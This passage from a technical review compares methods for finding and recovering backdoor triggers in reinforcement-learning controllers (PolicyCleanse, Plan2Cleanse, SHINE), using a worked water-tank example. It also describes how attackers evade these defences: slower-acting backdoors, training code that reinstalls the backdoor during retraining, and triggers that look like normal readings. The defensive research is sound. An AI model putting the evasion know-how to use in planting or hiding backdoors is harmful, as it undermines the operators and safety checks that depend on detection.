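The clean and backdoored agents differed in more than the backdoor. In Run to Goal and You Shall Not Pass, the clean agents were feed-forward networks, which respond only to the current observation, and they learned by reinforcement. The backdoored agents were recurrent networks, which carry a memory from one step to the next, and they learned by imitating a mixture of winning and failing play. If recurrent networks trained by imitation are easier to disrupt, a search could separate the two groups without finding a trigger.

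In Sumo, both groups of agents used recurrent networks, but the backdoored agents often failed when an opponent did anything unfamiliar. Guo and colleagues report that even an untrained search policy could make them fail, and suggest that these agents had overfitted to normal opponents. We therefore learn least about the planted trigger from a successful search in Sumo, the one game where the two groups had matching networks.

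A better control would be a recurrent network trained to imitate only winning play. If the search found nothing in that network, the architecture and training method would no longer be plausible explanations.

### How closely the recovered actions match

Guo and colleagues compared the recovered actions with the planted ones in two ways. First, they measured the suspect agent's accumulated reward after each. The reward fell similarly after both, so the two had much the same effect.

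They then plotted the actions with t-SNE, a method for showing high-dimensional points in two dimensions that is designed to keep nearby points together. The recovered actions were separate from normal play in all four games. For humanoids, they were close to the planted trigger, but for ants, the planted trigger was on the boundary between normal and recovered actions. t-SNE doesn't reliably preserve distances between clusters, so the plots are only weak evidence that the recovered actions match the trigger.

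*PolicyGuard*, which has the same first author as *PolicyCleanse*, tests *PolicyCleanse* on the harder task of judging whether the backdoor is active at an individual time step. The score is the chance that a randomly chosen triggered step looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen normal one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. *PolicyCleanse* scored between 0.617 and 0.786 in the four games. These scores are compatible with its perfect classification of whole agents, because one working trigger is enough to flag an agent but may not help to recognize every triggered step.

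The score dropped to about 0.50 in every game on hard-coded backdoors, in which an if-statement outside the trained network switches to a failing policy when the trigger appears. *PolicyGuard* attributes this to the lack of a learned backdoor to optimize against. But *PolicyCleanse* only runs the suspect policy and never uses its gradients, so the lack of a learned backdoor should not be enough to defeat it. More likely, the search fails because the if-statement accepts only the exact trigger, so coming close earns no reward.

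Trained backdoors tolerate more error in the trigger. *TrojanTO* (2025) describes backdoors in simulated robots that respond to three altered readings. When random noise changed each trigger value by up to 5%, the attack's success rate fell from 0.895 to 0.885 on Hopper and from 0.980 to 0.897 on a walking robot, and stayed at 1.000 on Half Cheetah. This tolerance makes a trained backdoor easier to find, but it also lets a search succeed without recovering the attacker's exact trigger.

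### Searching a tree of actions

In *Plan2Cleanse*, Chen and colleagues search for the opponent's actions directly, without training a second policy. They use Monte Carlo tree search, a planning method best known from programs that play Go. Each node of the tree is a state of the simulated contest, and each branch is an action the opponent could take there. The suspect policy responds to that action, and the simulator advances one step. The search continues to a set depth of 10 steps for humanoids and 60 for ants.

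An action in these contests is a list of continuous joint commands, so a node can't have a branch for every possible action. With a fixed probability, the search tries an action chosen uniformly from the whole range. Otherwise it samples from the Voronoi cell of the best action so far, which is the region closer to that action than to any other already tried at the node.

For example, suppose an action is one number between −1 and 1, and the search has tried −0.6, 0.1 and 0.7. If 0.7 worked best, its cell runs from 0.4 to 1. If the next sample is 0.5 and works better still, the search then concentrates on the cell around 0.5, which runs from 0.3 to 0.6 and is half as wide.

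The score is the suspect policy's return with the sign reversed. After each trial, the search updates the value of the opponent's action with

$$\hat Q(s_t, a_t) \leftarrow r_t^{-} + \gamma \max_{a_{t+1}} \hat Q(s_{t+1}, a_{t+1})$$

where rₜ⁻ is minus the suspect policy's reward at that step. The maximum matters when triggers are rare. If 99 continuations score 0 and one scores 100, the average is 1 and the search might abandon the branch. With the maximum, the branch keeps a value of 100.

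In a noisy simulator, the top-scoring candidate may have scored well partly by chance. If a harmless policy's returns have a standard deviation of 10, the lowest return in 1,000 rollouts will typically be about 32 below the average. A defender therefore has to replay the best candidates under fresh random conditions. Chen and colleagues replay their candidates. They also found no false alarms in 100,000 test episodes with random noise added to the rewards, but noise in the rewards is easier to handle than noise in the physical process.

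The rules for accepting a trigger resemble those of *PolicyCleanse*. The trigger must make a humanoid fall or, for an ant, produce a return low enough to give an anomaly index above 4, this time calculated relative to 500 random action sequences.

### Detection rates, including random search

Chen and colleagues also ran tests on a simulated mobile-phone network. The suspect policy uses measurements from the phones to assign them to base stations and set transmission power. A hostile phone activates the backdoor by sending a particular sequence of signal measurements. The backdoored policies fall into three groups according to how readily they respond to the trigger. A candidate sequence counts as a trigger if it disconnects another phone that had a stable signal.

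The table gives the average share of seeds on which each method found a working trigger, with up to 1,000 episodes per seed.

| Setting | Random search | *PolicyCleanse* | *Plan2Cleanse* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.586 | 0.595 | 0.946 |
| Humanoid | 0.030 | 0.609 | 0.997 |
| Phone network, most responsive | 0.013 | 0.949 | 0.936 |
| Phone network, moderately responsive | 0.020 | 0.484 | 0.906 |
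| Phone network, least responsive | 0.015 | 0.121 | 0.735 |

*Plan2Cleanse* has the clearest advantage on the least responsive phone-network backdoors, while training an opponent works equally well when the backdoor responds readily. Chen and colleagues note that the original *PolicyCleanse* experiments reached about 80% on Humanoid with 3,000 episodes, so part of the gap on Humanoid comes from the smaller episode budget in this comparison.

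*Plan2Cleanse* also needed less simulation than *PolicyCleanse*. It used an average of 46 simulated steps per trigger on Humanoid, compared with 765, and 384 on Ant, compared with 1,296. Forty-six steps is less than five ten-step sequences, so the average probably includes many variations on triggers already found. A defender would care more about the time to the first trigger.

The Ant row is the most informative about the benchmark itself because random search did almost as well as *PolicyCleanse*. The difference of 0.009 is far smaller than the standard deviations across backdoored models, which were 0.235 and 0.175. On Ant with this budget, there is no evidence that training an opponent works better than moving at random. The earlier *PolicyCleanse* experiments could not reveal this problem because they did not include random search.

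If every random sequence is equally likely to succeed, the results imply a chance per sequence of about 1 in 1,100 on Ant and 1 in 33,000 on Humanoid. To match *Plan2Cleanse*, random search would need about 3,300 sequences per seed on Ant, 190,000 on Humanoid and 88,000 on the least responsive phone-network backdoors. It would actually need more, because some models and starts are harder than others. Even so, the Humanoid and phone-network results are much better evidence for the tree search than the Ant result.

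Random movement probably activates many of the Ant backdoors. Chen and colleagues suggest that an ant's limited range of movement makes an accidental match more likely. Random search could also succeed because the Ant threshold is too easy to cross by chance, but then the full tree search would probably have found triggers in clean models, and it found none. If returns followed a bell curve, a random sequence would have an anomaly index above 4 about once in 32,000 attempts, and random search would succeed on only about 3% of seeds, though real returns may have more extreme values.

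The repair results give another reason for caution about Ant. *Plan2Cleanse* leaves the policy unchanged and monitors the opponent's actions during play. When an action is close to a recorded trigger, it simulates alternative replies and picks the best. On Humanoid, this raised the win rate under attack from 34.7% to 53.3%, compared with 39.7% for *PolicyCleanse*. On Ant, *Plan2Cleanse* reached 31.3% and *PolicyCleanse* 40.3%, even though *Plan2Cleanse* had found Ant triggers on many more seeds. Chen and colleagues attribute the weaker repair to the difficulty of the task, but it could also occur if many recorded triggers were far from the planted one.

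The reported distances do not rule that out. On Humanoid, recovered triggers were on average 2.5 from the planted one, compared with 3.7 for normal play. On Ant, the distances were 1.9 and 2.4. Chen and colleagues take this as evidence that the search recovers the true backdoor pattern, but they give no distance for random sequences. If the figures are averages per step and each joint command runs from −1 to 1, a random humanoid action would be at least about 2.4 from any planted action, and a random ant action at least about 1.6. The recovered triggers may therefore be no closer to the planted ones than random movements.

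### What a low return leaves unexplained

Both methods treat a sufficiently bad outcome as evidence of a backdoor, but a clean agent can also do badly because it has ordinary weaknesses or because an opponent has learned to defeat it. The checks on clean agents make these explanations less likely in the benchmarks, but they don't establish a false-alarm rate for controllers with different weaknesses from training.

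The search can also miss real backdoors. On the least responsive phone-network policies, *Plan2Cleanse* failed on about a quarter of seeds. Chen and colleagues recommend repeating the search with new seeds. At that failure rate, three independent attempts would miss only about 2% of backdoors. Repetition helps much less if the trigger is so narrow that only an exact match affects the return.

An attacker who knows the detection method can try to evade it by making the victim fail more slowly. Guo and colleagues tested this by repeatedly adjusting the failing behavior until *PolicyCleanse* no longer detected it. The resulting backdoors escaped detection in all four games, but took 14% to 59% longer to make the victim fail, and the attack's effectiveness dropped by more than 19.6%. In three of the games, the victim failed hardly more often than a clean agent. Guo and colleagues suggest that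 a recurrent network has trouble remembering for long that it has seen the trigger.

That drawback for the attacker may not apply to a process controller such as the tank's, where damage is slow anyway. The policy also doesn't need to remember the trigger if the trigger persists. A 50-step wait is ample time for a robot to fall, but it would be only 50 seconds for the tank.

In the robot contests, both methods search only over another agent's movements. The phone-network experiment is closer to a sensor attack because the hostile phone supplies measurements that the controller reads, but the search covers only what that one phone can send and doesn't choose which of the controller's readings to falsify.

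For Atari games, *Plan2Cleanse* changes the observation, but it removes suspected triggers instead of adding them. It divides each frame into 49 squares, paints over one at a time and records when this changes the policy's action. A frame counts only if exactly one square has this effect when painted over. The method requires frames that already contain the trigger.

The Atari test also leaves little margin between backdoored and clean policies. In 1,000 frames from a policy with a square trigger, 15 were usable, and 14 of those pointed to the correct location. For a clean policy, 18 frames were usable, and 9 of those agreed on one location. Chen and colleagues dismiss the clean result partly because 9 is less than 1% of all frames, but the 14 frames from the backdoored policy are only 1.4%.

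### A version for a single plant controller

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have searched initial states, disturbances or sensor values for a backdoor in a single plant controller. The nearest work on a controller that reads telemetry is *ORAN-DEFEND* (Uddin, Lotfi and colleagues, 2026), which filters the readings instead. It studies a policy for a mobile network that receives eight measurements at each of 20 time steps, or 160 numbers. The method uses clean runs to find the few directions in which these numbers normally vary, and removes all other variation from each observation before it reaches the policy.

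The filter restored the full return against four types of attack. However, Uddin and colleagues had confined those triggers to the directions that the filter removes, so success was almost guaranteed. When the trigger looked like a legitimate signal, the filter's detector did no better than chance. A search would therefore be most useful for triggers that look like ordinary readings, which this kind of filter does not remove.

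Adaptive stress testing is one model for such a search. It trains an agent to choose disturbances that make a system fail, while treating the system as a black box (*Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*, 2026). An early application tested an aircraft collision-avoidance system by searching for the most likely paths to a mid-air collision. The disturbances correspond to the opponent's moves in *PolicyCleanse*.

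Stress testing also favors likely failures, because it is meant to find accidents that could happen in service. A backdoor search should drop or weaken that preference, since an attacker has good reason to choose a rare trigger. The estimated probability of a recovered trigger is still useful for judging whether it could occur without an attacker.

The simplest of these experiments starts the simulator in many different states and runs the controller from each. This suits a backdoor described in *Trojan Attacks on Neural Network Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026), in which a hidden network multiplies a robot's wheel speeds by a number that is normally about 1. When the robot enters a 20-by-20-centimeter area near its charging station, the number falls towards zero and the robot almost stops. On a floor four meters square, a grid of 400 starting points spaced 20 centimeters apart would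 include one in that area, so finding the trigger would not require a learned search.

The tank needs more starts because its trigger region is smaller. As calculated earlier, 2,700 random starts spread over the normal range give a 95% chance that at least one lands in it. At 600 steps each, they take about 1.6 million steps, which run in less than three minutes at 10,000 steps per second. But the simulator has to hold the inflow and temperature at their starting values. If they drift out of the trigger region after ten seconds, the outlet reopens and the return barely changes.

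The two-phase design of *PolicyCleanse* would fail here for the same reason. The tank policy has no memory and recovers as soon as the trigger ends, so the trigger would have to stay on during the observing phase.

The starting state also has to make the wrong action harmful. In the intersection crash that Rathbun and colleagues produced, another vehicle was in the way, but the same action on an empty road might do no damage. Similarly, in the phone network that Chen and colleagues studied, strong signals from nearby base stations hid the backdoor's effect. With phones far from a base station, *Plan2Cleanse* found triggers on 72% of seeds. A tank search should include starts with the water already close to the brim.

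A disturbance search changes conditions during the rollout. For the tank, it could choose a new inflow and temperature every minute for ten minutes, for a total of 20 numbers. Each minute would be one level of a search tree like the one in *Plan2Cleanse*.

The return is a poor guide at that pace. If the water starts on target and rises by a millimeter per second, as before, the penalty for the first minute is only 1.8, compared with 3 in normal operation, so the search would abandon the trigger after that minute. If it held each setting for five minutes, the penalty would be 45 compared with the usual 15, and the search could use that difference to find the trigger.

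A disturbance search will also find conditions that no controller could handle. If more water flows in than a fully open outlet can release, the tank overflows under any policy. The replanning step in *Plan2Cleanse* suggests a way to exclude these cases, which is to score a condition c by how much better another sequence of actions would have done:

$$\text{score}(c) = \max_{a_{1:H}} G(c, a_{1:H}) - G(c, \pi)$$

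G is the return over H steps, and the score is G with the best actions a planner can find minus G with the suspect policy π. Suppose the level rises by a millimeter per second for ten minutes in two tests, first because the inflow exceeds the outlet's capacity and then because the backdoor has shut the outlet. The policy's return is −180 both times. The score is 0 in the first test because no valve setting helps, and about 150 in the second because a working controller would have a return of about −30.

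The planner has to look far enough ahead. Chen and colleagues found that four steps were enough for Humanoid, but in the tank four steps is four seconds, and shutting the outlet for that long raises the water by only four millimeters. A crude planner for the tank could hold the valve at each of 11 openings for the full ten minutes, which takes 6,600 simulated steps per condition and runs in about two-thirds of a second. A high score can still come from an ordinary training flaw, so it identifies behavior worth investigating but does not prove that someone planted it.

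**Sensor values.** A third search looks for triggers that consist of falsified sensor readings. The defender overwrites a reading before it reaches the policy and lets the simulated machine continue from its true state. *Angel or Demon* (2026) explains how an attacker might produce some of the published triggers this way, for example by interfering with Lunar Lander's force sensor or Hopper's motion sensor.

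At the same speed, running a full rollout for every setting in the tank sweeps described earlier would take 24 seconds for single readings and an hour for the 60,000 settings of two readings. The score above is less useful here because the planner acts on the true state while the policy acts on false readings. Even a clean policy will score badly if the level reading is false. The defender still has to look for abrupt changes in the action, or for harm from a reading that should hardly matter.

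A guided search could save the most work when the trigger is a sequence. If a trigger consists of two falsified pairs, one after the other, there are 3.6 billion combinations, and simulating them all would take almost seven years. The basic tank policy can't contain such a backdoor, because it has no memory, but a recurrent controller can. A tree search would find the trigger efficiently only if the first pair already changed the return. If the network shows no outward reaction until the second pair arrives, the tree search has no more information to guide it than a random search does.

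## Evidence from records of controller failures

A search before deployment has to find the trigger without any recorded examples of it. If an attacker has already used the backdoor, the logs include observations that contain the trigger, and the defender has to identify those observations and the readings that form the trigger. *SHINE*, the defense by Yuan and colleagues, works from such records. It needs the policy's weights and recordings of the policy running in an environment where the trigger sometimes appears, but not the critic or a clean environment.

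### Finding the time steps that explain a low return

*SHINE*'s first stage uses EDGE, an existing method. According to *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025), EDGE learns to predict the final reward of a recorded episode and outputs a set of important time steps as its explanation.

A recurrent network first summarizes each step together with what came before it. A Gaussian process, a statistical model that makes similar predictions for similar inputs, then turns each summary into a single value fₜ. The predicted return is a weighted sum of these values:

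$$\hat y = \sum_{t} w_t f_t$$

A small network chooses the weights wₜ separately for each run, because the trigger can appear at different times. The defender keeps the steps with the largest weights in the failed runs, assuming the trigger was probably present at those steps.

Yuan and colleagues also skipped this selection on Pong and passed every recorded state to the second stage. The repaired policy then scored 0.109 in an environment where the trigger sometimes appeared, compared with 0.728 for the full method.

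The steps that best explain a low return may not be the ones that contain the trigger, especially when damage builds up slowly. Suppose the trigger makes the policy close the tank's outlet for five minutes and then disappears. The water stays far too high for some time afterwards, and those later steps also predict a low return. But by then the policy is correctly holding the outlet fully open, so an explanation of its action would point to the level reading rather than the trigger.

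*A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an alternative that replaces the policy's actions with random ones at selected steps. A step is not critical if randomizing its action makes little difference to the final reward. Using this method on a controller would require a simulator that can replay the failed run.

### Finding the readings that explain the action

The second stage looks for the fewest readings that still make the policy act as it did at the selected steps. It multiplies each observation s by a mask m of zeros and ones, which keeps some readings and sets the rest to zero. Each mask entry is 1 with probability θⱼ, and the search adjusts these probabilities to solve

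$$\max_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\in D}\ \mathbb{E}_{m\sim \mathrm{Bern}(\theta)}\big[\log \pi(a \mid s\odot m)\big] - \lambda R(\theta)$$

D is the set of selected observations and recorded actions. The first term is high when the policy would probably take the recorded action after seeing only the kept readings. R(θ) is a penalty on the size of the probabilities, which pushes the search to drop readings it doesn't need. (The paper prints a plus sign before the penalty, which would reward keeping every reading and is presumably a slip.)

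A mask of zeros and ones has no gradient, so during the search Yuan and colleagues replace it with a smooth random approximation whose values are usually close to 0 or 1. For a patch or a similar fixed change, they then average the kept values over the selected steps and treat the result as the trigger. When the trigger is another agent's behavior, they instead average the kept values at each step of a short time window, which gives a sequence.

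The defender has to choose the penalty weight λ without knowing the trigger. On Pong, tripling λ from its default of 0.0001 reduced the repaired policy's score without the trigger from 0.734 to 0.522.

### Recovery of planted triggers

Yuan and colleagues score a recovered patch by its overlap with the planted one, using the F1 measure described earlier. In the robot contests, they compare the recovered trigger actions with the planted ones, but they don't say how close two continuous actions must be to count as a match.

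The table gives this fidelity score, followed by the policy's results in an environment where the trigger sometimes appears.

| Task | Fidelity | Before repair | After retraining with the recovered trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 0.998 | −0.010 | 0.728 |
| Breakout | 0.997 | 16.40 | 28.63 |
| Space Invaders | 0.998 | 108.3 | 832.9 |
| StarCraft, QMIX | 0.936 | 19.6% | 99.1% |
| StarCraft, COMA | 0.936 | 62.0% | 92.3% |
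| You Shall Not Pass | 0.930 | 17.9% | 48.2% |
| Sumo | 0.973 | 10.4% | 32.4% |
| Run to Goal (four-legged) | 0.981 | 16.2% | 52.4% |

These scores are far above those of the Neural Cleanse baseline, and the last three rows involve continuous actions. The repair results are less direct evidence of accurate recovery. The repaired Breakout and Space Invaders policies scored higher than the backdoored ones had without any trigger (22.33 and 685.3), so some of the improvement must come from the extra training.

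*SHINE* also needed few failures on Pong. Its fidelity was 0.998 with 100 failed and 900 successful runs, and 0.978 with 20 failed and 180 successful runs. Failures made up 10% of the runs in both cases, so the test doesn't show how well the method would work on an operator's log with 20 failures among thousands of normal runs.

Another Pong test varied how often the trigger appeared. At the lowest setting, the trigger had a 10% chance of appearing at each time step, so only about one 100-step stretch in 38,000 would be free of it. Yuan and colleagues describe this rate as very infrequent, but a real attacker might show the trigger once and then wait for months.

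The method explains whatever actions preceded a failure and doesn't determine whether the policy has a backdoor, so a recovered trigger is not by itself evidence of an attack. Yuan and colleagues recommend applying the method to any policy because retraining did little harm to clean ones, but they report no false-alarm rate for that use.

### Results from other groups

In *Plan2Cleanse*, Chen and colleagues tried to use *SHINE* as a baseline on Atari games. They ran the official code and exchanged several emails with *SHINE*'s first author, but could not reproduce its published performance. They give no figures, so it is unclear whether the trigger recovery or the retraining fell short.

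Yu and colleagues report much better results. On a scale where 1 means a defense fully restored the policy's clean performance, *SHINE* averaged 1.074 against ordinary attacks. Its score dropped to 0.722 against an attack that limits its changes to the reward, and to 0.875 and 0.840 against two kinds of sequential trigger. However, they don't explain how they ran *SHINE*. Their results for three other defenses on the attacked QMIX team match those of Yuan and colleagues to the decimal, even though the untreated teams' win rates differ between the two papers. The table may therefore combine new measurements with published ones, which makes it weak evidence of a successful reproduction.

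*PolicyGuard* tests an adapted version of *SHINE* on recognizing individual triggered steps. The adapted version ranked a triggered step above a normal one between 78.1% and 82.9% of the time across seven games, and did slightly better on the hard-coded backdoors that *PolicyCleanse* failed on. Working from recordings helps with such backdoors because the recordings already contain the attacker's trigger, even if only an exact match activates them.

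Attackers may also be able to defeat the repair. In *Beyond Training-time Poisoning*, Vyas and colleagues report that their backdoor for already trained policies also evaded *SHINE*. They hid another attack in the training code that stores recent experience. A defender who retrains with that code reinstalls the backdoor, even if they recovered the trigger accurately.

### Applying the mask to sensor readings

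The tank example shows how the second stage could work on sensor data. Suppose the log records that the policy shut the outlet when the level was 1, the inflow −1 and the temperature 2, all in standard deviations from the mean. The defender masks a reading by setting it to zero, which replaces it with its mean. The policy opens the outlet to 0.9 if the defender keeps only the level, to 0.4 if only the inflow, and to 0.5 if only the temperature. It shuts the outlet only if the mask keeps both the inflow and the temperature, the two readings in the trigger.

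The same procedure fails on raw readings. The policy treats a level of zero as an empty tank and shuts the outlet. The mask can therefore drop every reading and still reproduce the recorded action, so the recovered trigger contains no readings.

Standardizing doesn't help if the trigger includes a value close to the mean. If the backdoor required an average inflow, masking the inflow would still satisfy that condition, and the search would drop the condition from the trigger. Raw triggers that include a value of zero have the same problem, and Ma and colleagues list several. Yuan and colleagues tested an all-zero patch on Pong and report a repaired score of 0.725, but they give no fidelity score for it.

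It would be better to replace each masked reading with values drawn at random from normal runs. A random inflow would land in the tank's trigger range only about 5% of the time, so reproducing the action reliably would require leaving the inflow unmasked. Readings that depend on each other, such as the sine and cosine of a pendulum's angle, should be masked together, but not by setting them to zero, because no angle has a sine and cosine that are both zero.

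When a controller has few sensors, the defender can try every candidate mask on each suspicious observation instead of learning one, which avoids the need for gradients. Four readings have only 16 possible masks, and eight have 256. Bipedal Walker has 24 readings, and the defender can try all 2,324 masks that keep between one and three of them.

To remove false triggers, Yuan and colleagues discard a recovered patch if it covers too much of the observation, and suggest a limit of 5%. That allows about 19 readings out of 380 but only 0.4 out of 8, so the filter would reject every trigger recovered from a controller with eight sensors. Even a one-sensor trigger would pass only if the observation had more than 20 readings. A limit on the number of readings, such as three, makes more sense for controllers with few sensors.

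Averaging the kept values gives a single point, even if the backdoor responds to a range. The lowest and highest values show more of that range. If 20 independent triggered observations are spread evenly across the temperature range, these two values will on average span about 90% of it. Averaging can also produce a point that doesn't activate the backdoor. If a pendulum policy had triggers at speeds of 8 and −8, the average could be close to 0.

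Wrongly selected steps cause a similar error. The tank's trigger requires a temperature between 1.9 and 2.1, and the temperature averages 0 in ordinary steps. If more than 5% of the selected steps are ordinary, their overall average falls below 1.9 and the recovered trigger does not work.

The first stage may well make that many mistakes. Suppose it ranks a triggered step above a normal one 80% of the time, about as well as in the *PolicyGuard* test. If both groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width and 10% of steps are triggered, then even with a cutoff that admits only 1% of normal steps, four out of ten selected steps would be normal. Taking the median of the selected steps would help, because it should stay inside the trigger's range as long as clearly more than half of them contain the trigger.

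### Failure records compared with a search before deployment

Failure records become available only after the damage has occurred. Yuan and colleagues call their method a postmortem defense and acknowledge that a single activation can be damaging in extremely critical applications. Losing 20 games of Pong is harmless, but few operators would accept 20 flooded tank rooms to diagnose a backdoor.

Investigators can find a trigger in logs only if someone has used it or it has occurred naturally, and only if the logs contain the observation exactly as the policy received it. If an attacker falsifies a temperature reading between the sensor and the controller, and the plant records the temperature at the sensor, the log won't contain the trigger.

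Some trigger activations cause no failure. If the tank's trigger appears for only one second, the return barely changes. Yuan and colleagues would consider such an attack unsuccessful, but an attacker could use it to test the trigger without causing harm. To catch such a test, a defender would have to look for abrupt changes in the action, even in successful runs.

A log that contains the trigger can save most of the search. A sweep over every pair of the tank's readings takes 60,000 queries. With one triggered observation, the defender can try all 16 masks and then find the edges of the trigger region with about 40 more queries. The defender also learns that the trigger can occur in practice, which a search in an idealized simulator may not show.

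Investigators cannot tell from the log alone whether a failure came from an attack or from an ordinary flaw that appears at the same readings. Starting the simulator in the recovered state doesn't distinguish the two either, because a policy that learned to handle hot days badly would also act harmfully there.

### Backdoored controllers in operation

There seems to be no publicly documented case of a backdoored reinforcement-learning controller in operation. The real incidents that Vyas and colleagues cite are ordinary software compromises: hijacked names of model repositories on Hugging Face, a malicious package that imitated a PyTorch component, and the vulnerability CVE-2024-3094, which allowed attackers to run code remotely. These incidents show that attackers can tamper with the software developers download, but none involved a trained policy with a hidden trigger.

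*Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025) says that real-world evidence now exists for backdoors built into a network's structure, citing a scan of 4.47 million model versions on Hugging Face. The scan covers stored model files and does not document a controller failing because of a trigger.

The absence of known cases is only weak evidence that none have occurred. An operator whose controller misbehaves once would probably suspect a faulty sensor or poor training and might never examine the policy for a trigger. So far, all the evidence about recovering triggers from controllers comes from backdoors that researchers planted, using triggers they chose and environments they controlled.

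## How reliable recovered triggers are

Rollouts can establish that an input change found by a defender makes a controller fail. Even when it does, the change may not overlap the planted trigger region, the policy may not have a backdoor at all, and training the policy to ignore the change may not remove a backdoor that does exist.

### Partial overlap and incomplete repair

Suppose the tank's defender recovers the correct temperature range but gets the inflow wrong. The backdoor responds to an inflow between −1.1 and −0.9 standard deviations, and the search returns −1.0 to −0.6. The true range is 0.2 wide, the recovered range is 0.4 wide, and they share the 0.1 between −1.0 and −0.9. The recovered box therefore covers half of the true region, and only a quarter of the box is real. A common combined measure divides the shared part by everything that either range covers:

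$$\text{overlap ratio} = \frac{|B\cap \hat B|}{|B\cup \hat B|} = \frac{0.1}{0.5} = 0.2$$

Here B is the true region and B̂ is the recovered one. The ratio falls quickly as the ranges for more readings are slightly wrong. If the temperature range were off by the same proportions, the ratio would be about 0.05.

A defender who tested only the center of this box, at an inflow of −0.8, would see the outlet stay open and might dismiss a real backdoor. Retraining the policy to act normally throughout the box would leave the backdoor working between −1.1 and −1.0. Those states occur about once in 4,000 steps, and an attacker who controls the inflow can produce them on purpose.

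Calculating the overlap between a recovered trigger and the planted one requires knowing the planted one. *SHINE*'s developers could calculate its high fidelity scores because they had planted the triggers themselves. A buyer has to infer the overlap from how the controller behaves.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) distinguishes reconstructing the trigger condition from detecting a backdoor, producing one working trigger, and removing the behavior. Experiments on image classifiers in *Pick your Poison* support this distinction. Neural Cleanse and the paper's own method detected backdoors in larger models but often failed to reconstruct the exact trigger needed for repair. In smaller models, Neural Cleanse often missed the backdoor but could reconstruct the trigger closely when it found one. Most controllers are far smaller than even these smaller classifiers,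 so it is unclear which pattern would hold for them.

A defender can also remove a backdoor without recovering its trigger. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research agency's program on backdoors, TrojAI, describes a method called selective amnesia. The method retrains a network on random labels until the network forgets both its task and the backdoor, then teaches it the task again from a small set of correct examples. Reese and colleagues still consider complete removal an unsolved problem, because a defender can't be certain that nothing of the backdoor remains.

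### False triggers in clean networks

A universal adversarial perturbation is a single small change that makes a network misclassify most images it is added to, and even classifiers without a backdoor have them. *Pick your Poison* points out that searching for one optimizes the same loss as Neural Cleanse, so Neural Cleanse can find such a perturbation instead of the planted trigger.

The paper's remedy, calibrated inversion, starts by repairing a copy of the suspect network. The repair trains the copy on a small set of trusted images, pushing its internal representations away from the original's while keeping its weights close to the original's. The search then looks for a trigger T that minimizes

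$$\sum_x \Big[\ell\big(c, f(x\oplus T)\big) + \ell\big(y, f_r(x\oplus T)\big)\Big]$$

where f is the suspect network, f_r is the repaired copy, c is the suspected target class, y is the image's correct class and ⊕ means adding the trigger to the image. A universal perturbation should fool both networks, which makes the second term large. The planted trigger should fool only the suspect. (The printed detection score subtracts the repaired network's accuracy from the trigger's success rate on the suspect. A perfect backdoor trigger would then score 0 and a universal perturbation 1, so the paper presumably meant to subtract the trigger's success rate on the repaired network.)

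A defender could do the same with a controller by training a copy further in a trusted simulator. In the tank, a false level reading would change both policies' actions, while the planted combination of inflow and temperature would change only the suspect policy's. This works only if the extra training removes the backdoor, and in *BIRD*, fine-tuning in a clean environment did almost nothing against the Breakout backdoors. If the copy keeps its backdoor, the planted trigger affects both policies and the search rejects it.

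Reese and colleagues describe another filter, Ex-Ray, which checks triggers found by an ordinary search. For two classes, Ex-Ray finds the smallest set of neurons whose activations, when swapped between images of the two classes, also swap the network's outputs. If the recovered trigger works mainly through those neurons, Ex-Ray classifies it as natural. Adding this check improved Neural Cleanse's overall accuracy by 25%. For a controller, the equivalent comparison would be between a falsified low level and a genuine one, which should affect the same neurons.

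TrojAI also studied what Reese and colleagues call natural Trojans, which are weaknesses that a network develops by learning a misleading shortcut, such as associating cows with grass. An attacker can exploit one much like a planted trigger, so an operator should fix it, but it is no reason to accuse the vendor of planting a backdoor.

Neural Cleanse can flag clean networks as well as miss backdoored ones. It failed on seven combinations of architecture and dataset in Qiu and colleagues' experiments, flagging both the clean and the backdoored network in two and neither network in five.

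### Sensor dependence and reference controllers

A tank policy needs the water level to do its job, so it can't be immune to false level readings. Harm from falsifying an important sensor is therefore normal.

Clean reference controllers show how much harm overwriting an observation causes without a backdoor. Overwriting the level with −1.83 should shut the outlet in almost any competent tank controller, whereas overwriting the inflow and temperature with the trigger's values should shut it only in the backdoored one.

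Replaying the candidate on the references isn't quite a fair test, because the search chose that candidate for its effect on the suspect. Any clean controller may have a quirk that others lack, and a long search could find it. The defender should therefore run the same search, with the same budget, on every reference. Each search should look for a change that harms the controller it is run on but not the others. Otherwise, every search would return the falsified level and all the scores would be similar.

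If k of the n references score at least as high as the suspect, then

$$p = \frac{1+k}{n+1}$$

is the usual rank-based p-value. With 19 references and none scoring as high, p is 0.05. With four references, it can't go below 0.2.

This calculation assumes that a clean suspect would be comparable to the references, which is hard to arrange. In *PolicyCleanse*, some benign agents differed from the backdoored agents in both architecture and training. Cost is another obstacle, because a buyer who could train 19 equally good controllers would have little reason to buy one. Cheaper references can still reveal ordinary sensor dependence, but they may have more weaknesses of their own, which could hide a backdoor in the suspect.

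The same problem arises when agents compete, because an opponent can learn to defeat a clean agent. If the opponent's moves also defeat clean reference agents, they probably exploit a common weakness. If they defeat only the suspect agent, the defender still needs to train opponents against the reference agents, because each clean agent may have its own weakness.

### Triggers that a search misses

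Reese and colleagues report that trigger inversion can work poorly when several triggers lead to the same target, or when the trigger looks like ordinary data. Backdoors that respond only to images from certain classes also defeat most of the defenses that Qiu and colleagues discuss.

The equivalent in a controller would be a trigger that works only in certain states. Suppose the tank's backdoor also works only when the level is more than one standard deviation above its mean. Overwriting the inflow with −1 and the temperature with 2 would then activate the backdoor in only 16% of states. The normal policy shuts the outlet in another 16%, where the level is low. A search that requires success in 99% of states would reject this trigger.

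Grouping the states by level solves the problem in this case, because in every high-level state the outlet shuts when the normal policy would open it to at least 0.8. But the defender doesn't know which reading to group by, so they have to try each one, and a condition on two readings multiplies the number of groupings to try.

In-distribution triggers are easy to dismiss even after a search finds them. The traffic trigger that caused a crash was well inside the normal range of speeds and gaps, so a defender who looks only for unusual inputs would see nothing wrong. Comparing the controller's action with that of a clean controller in the same state would be a better check. Attackers can also design backdoors to resist trigger inversion, so a failed search is weaker evidence that a controller is clean if the attacker is capable.

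### How many clean controllers a test needs

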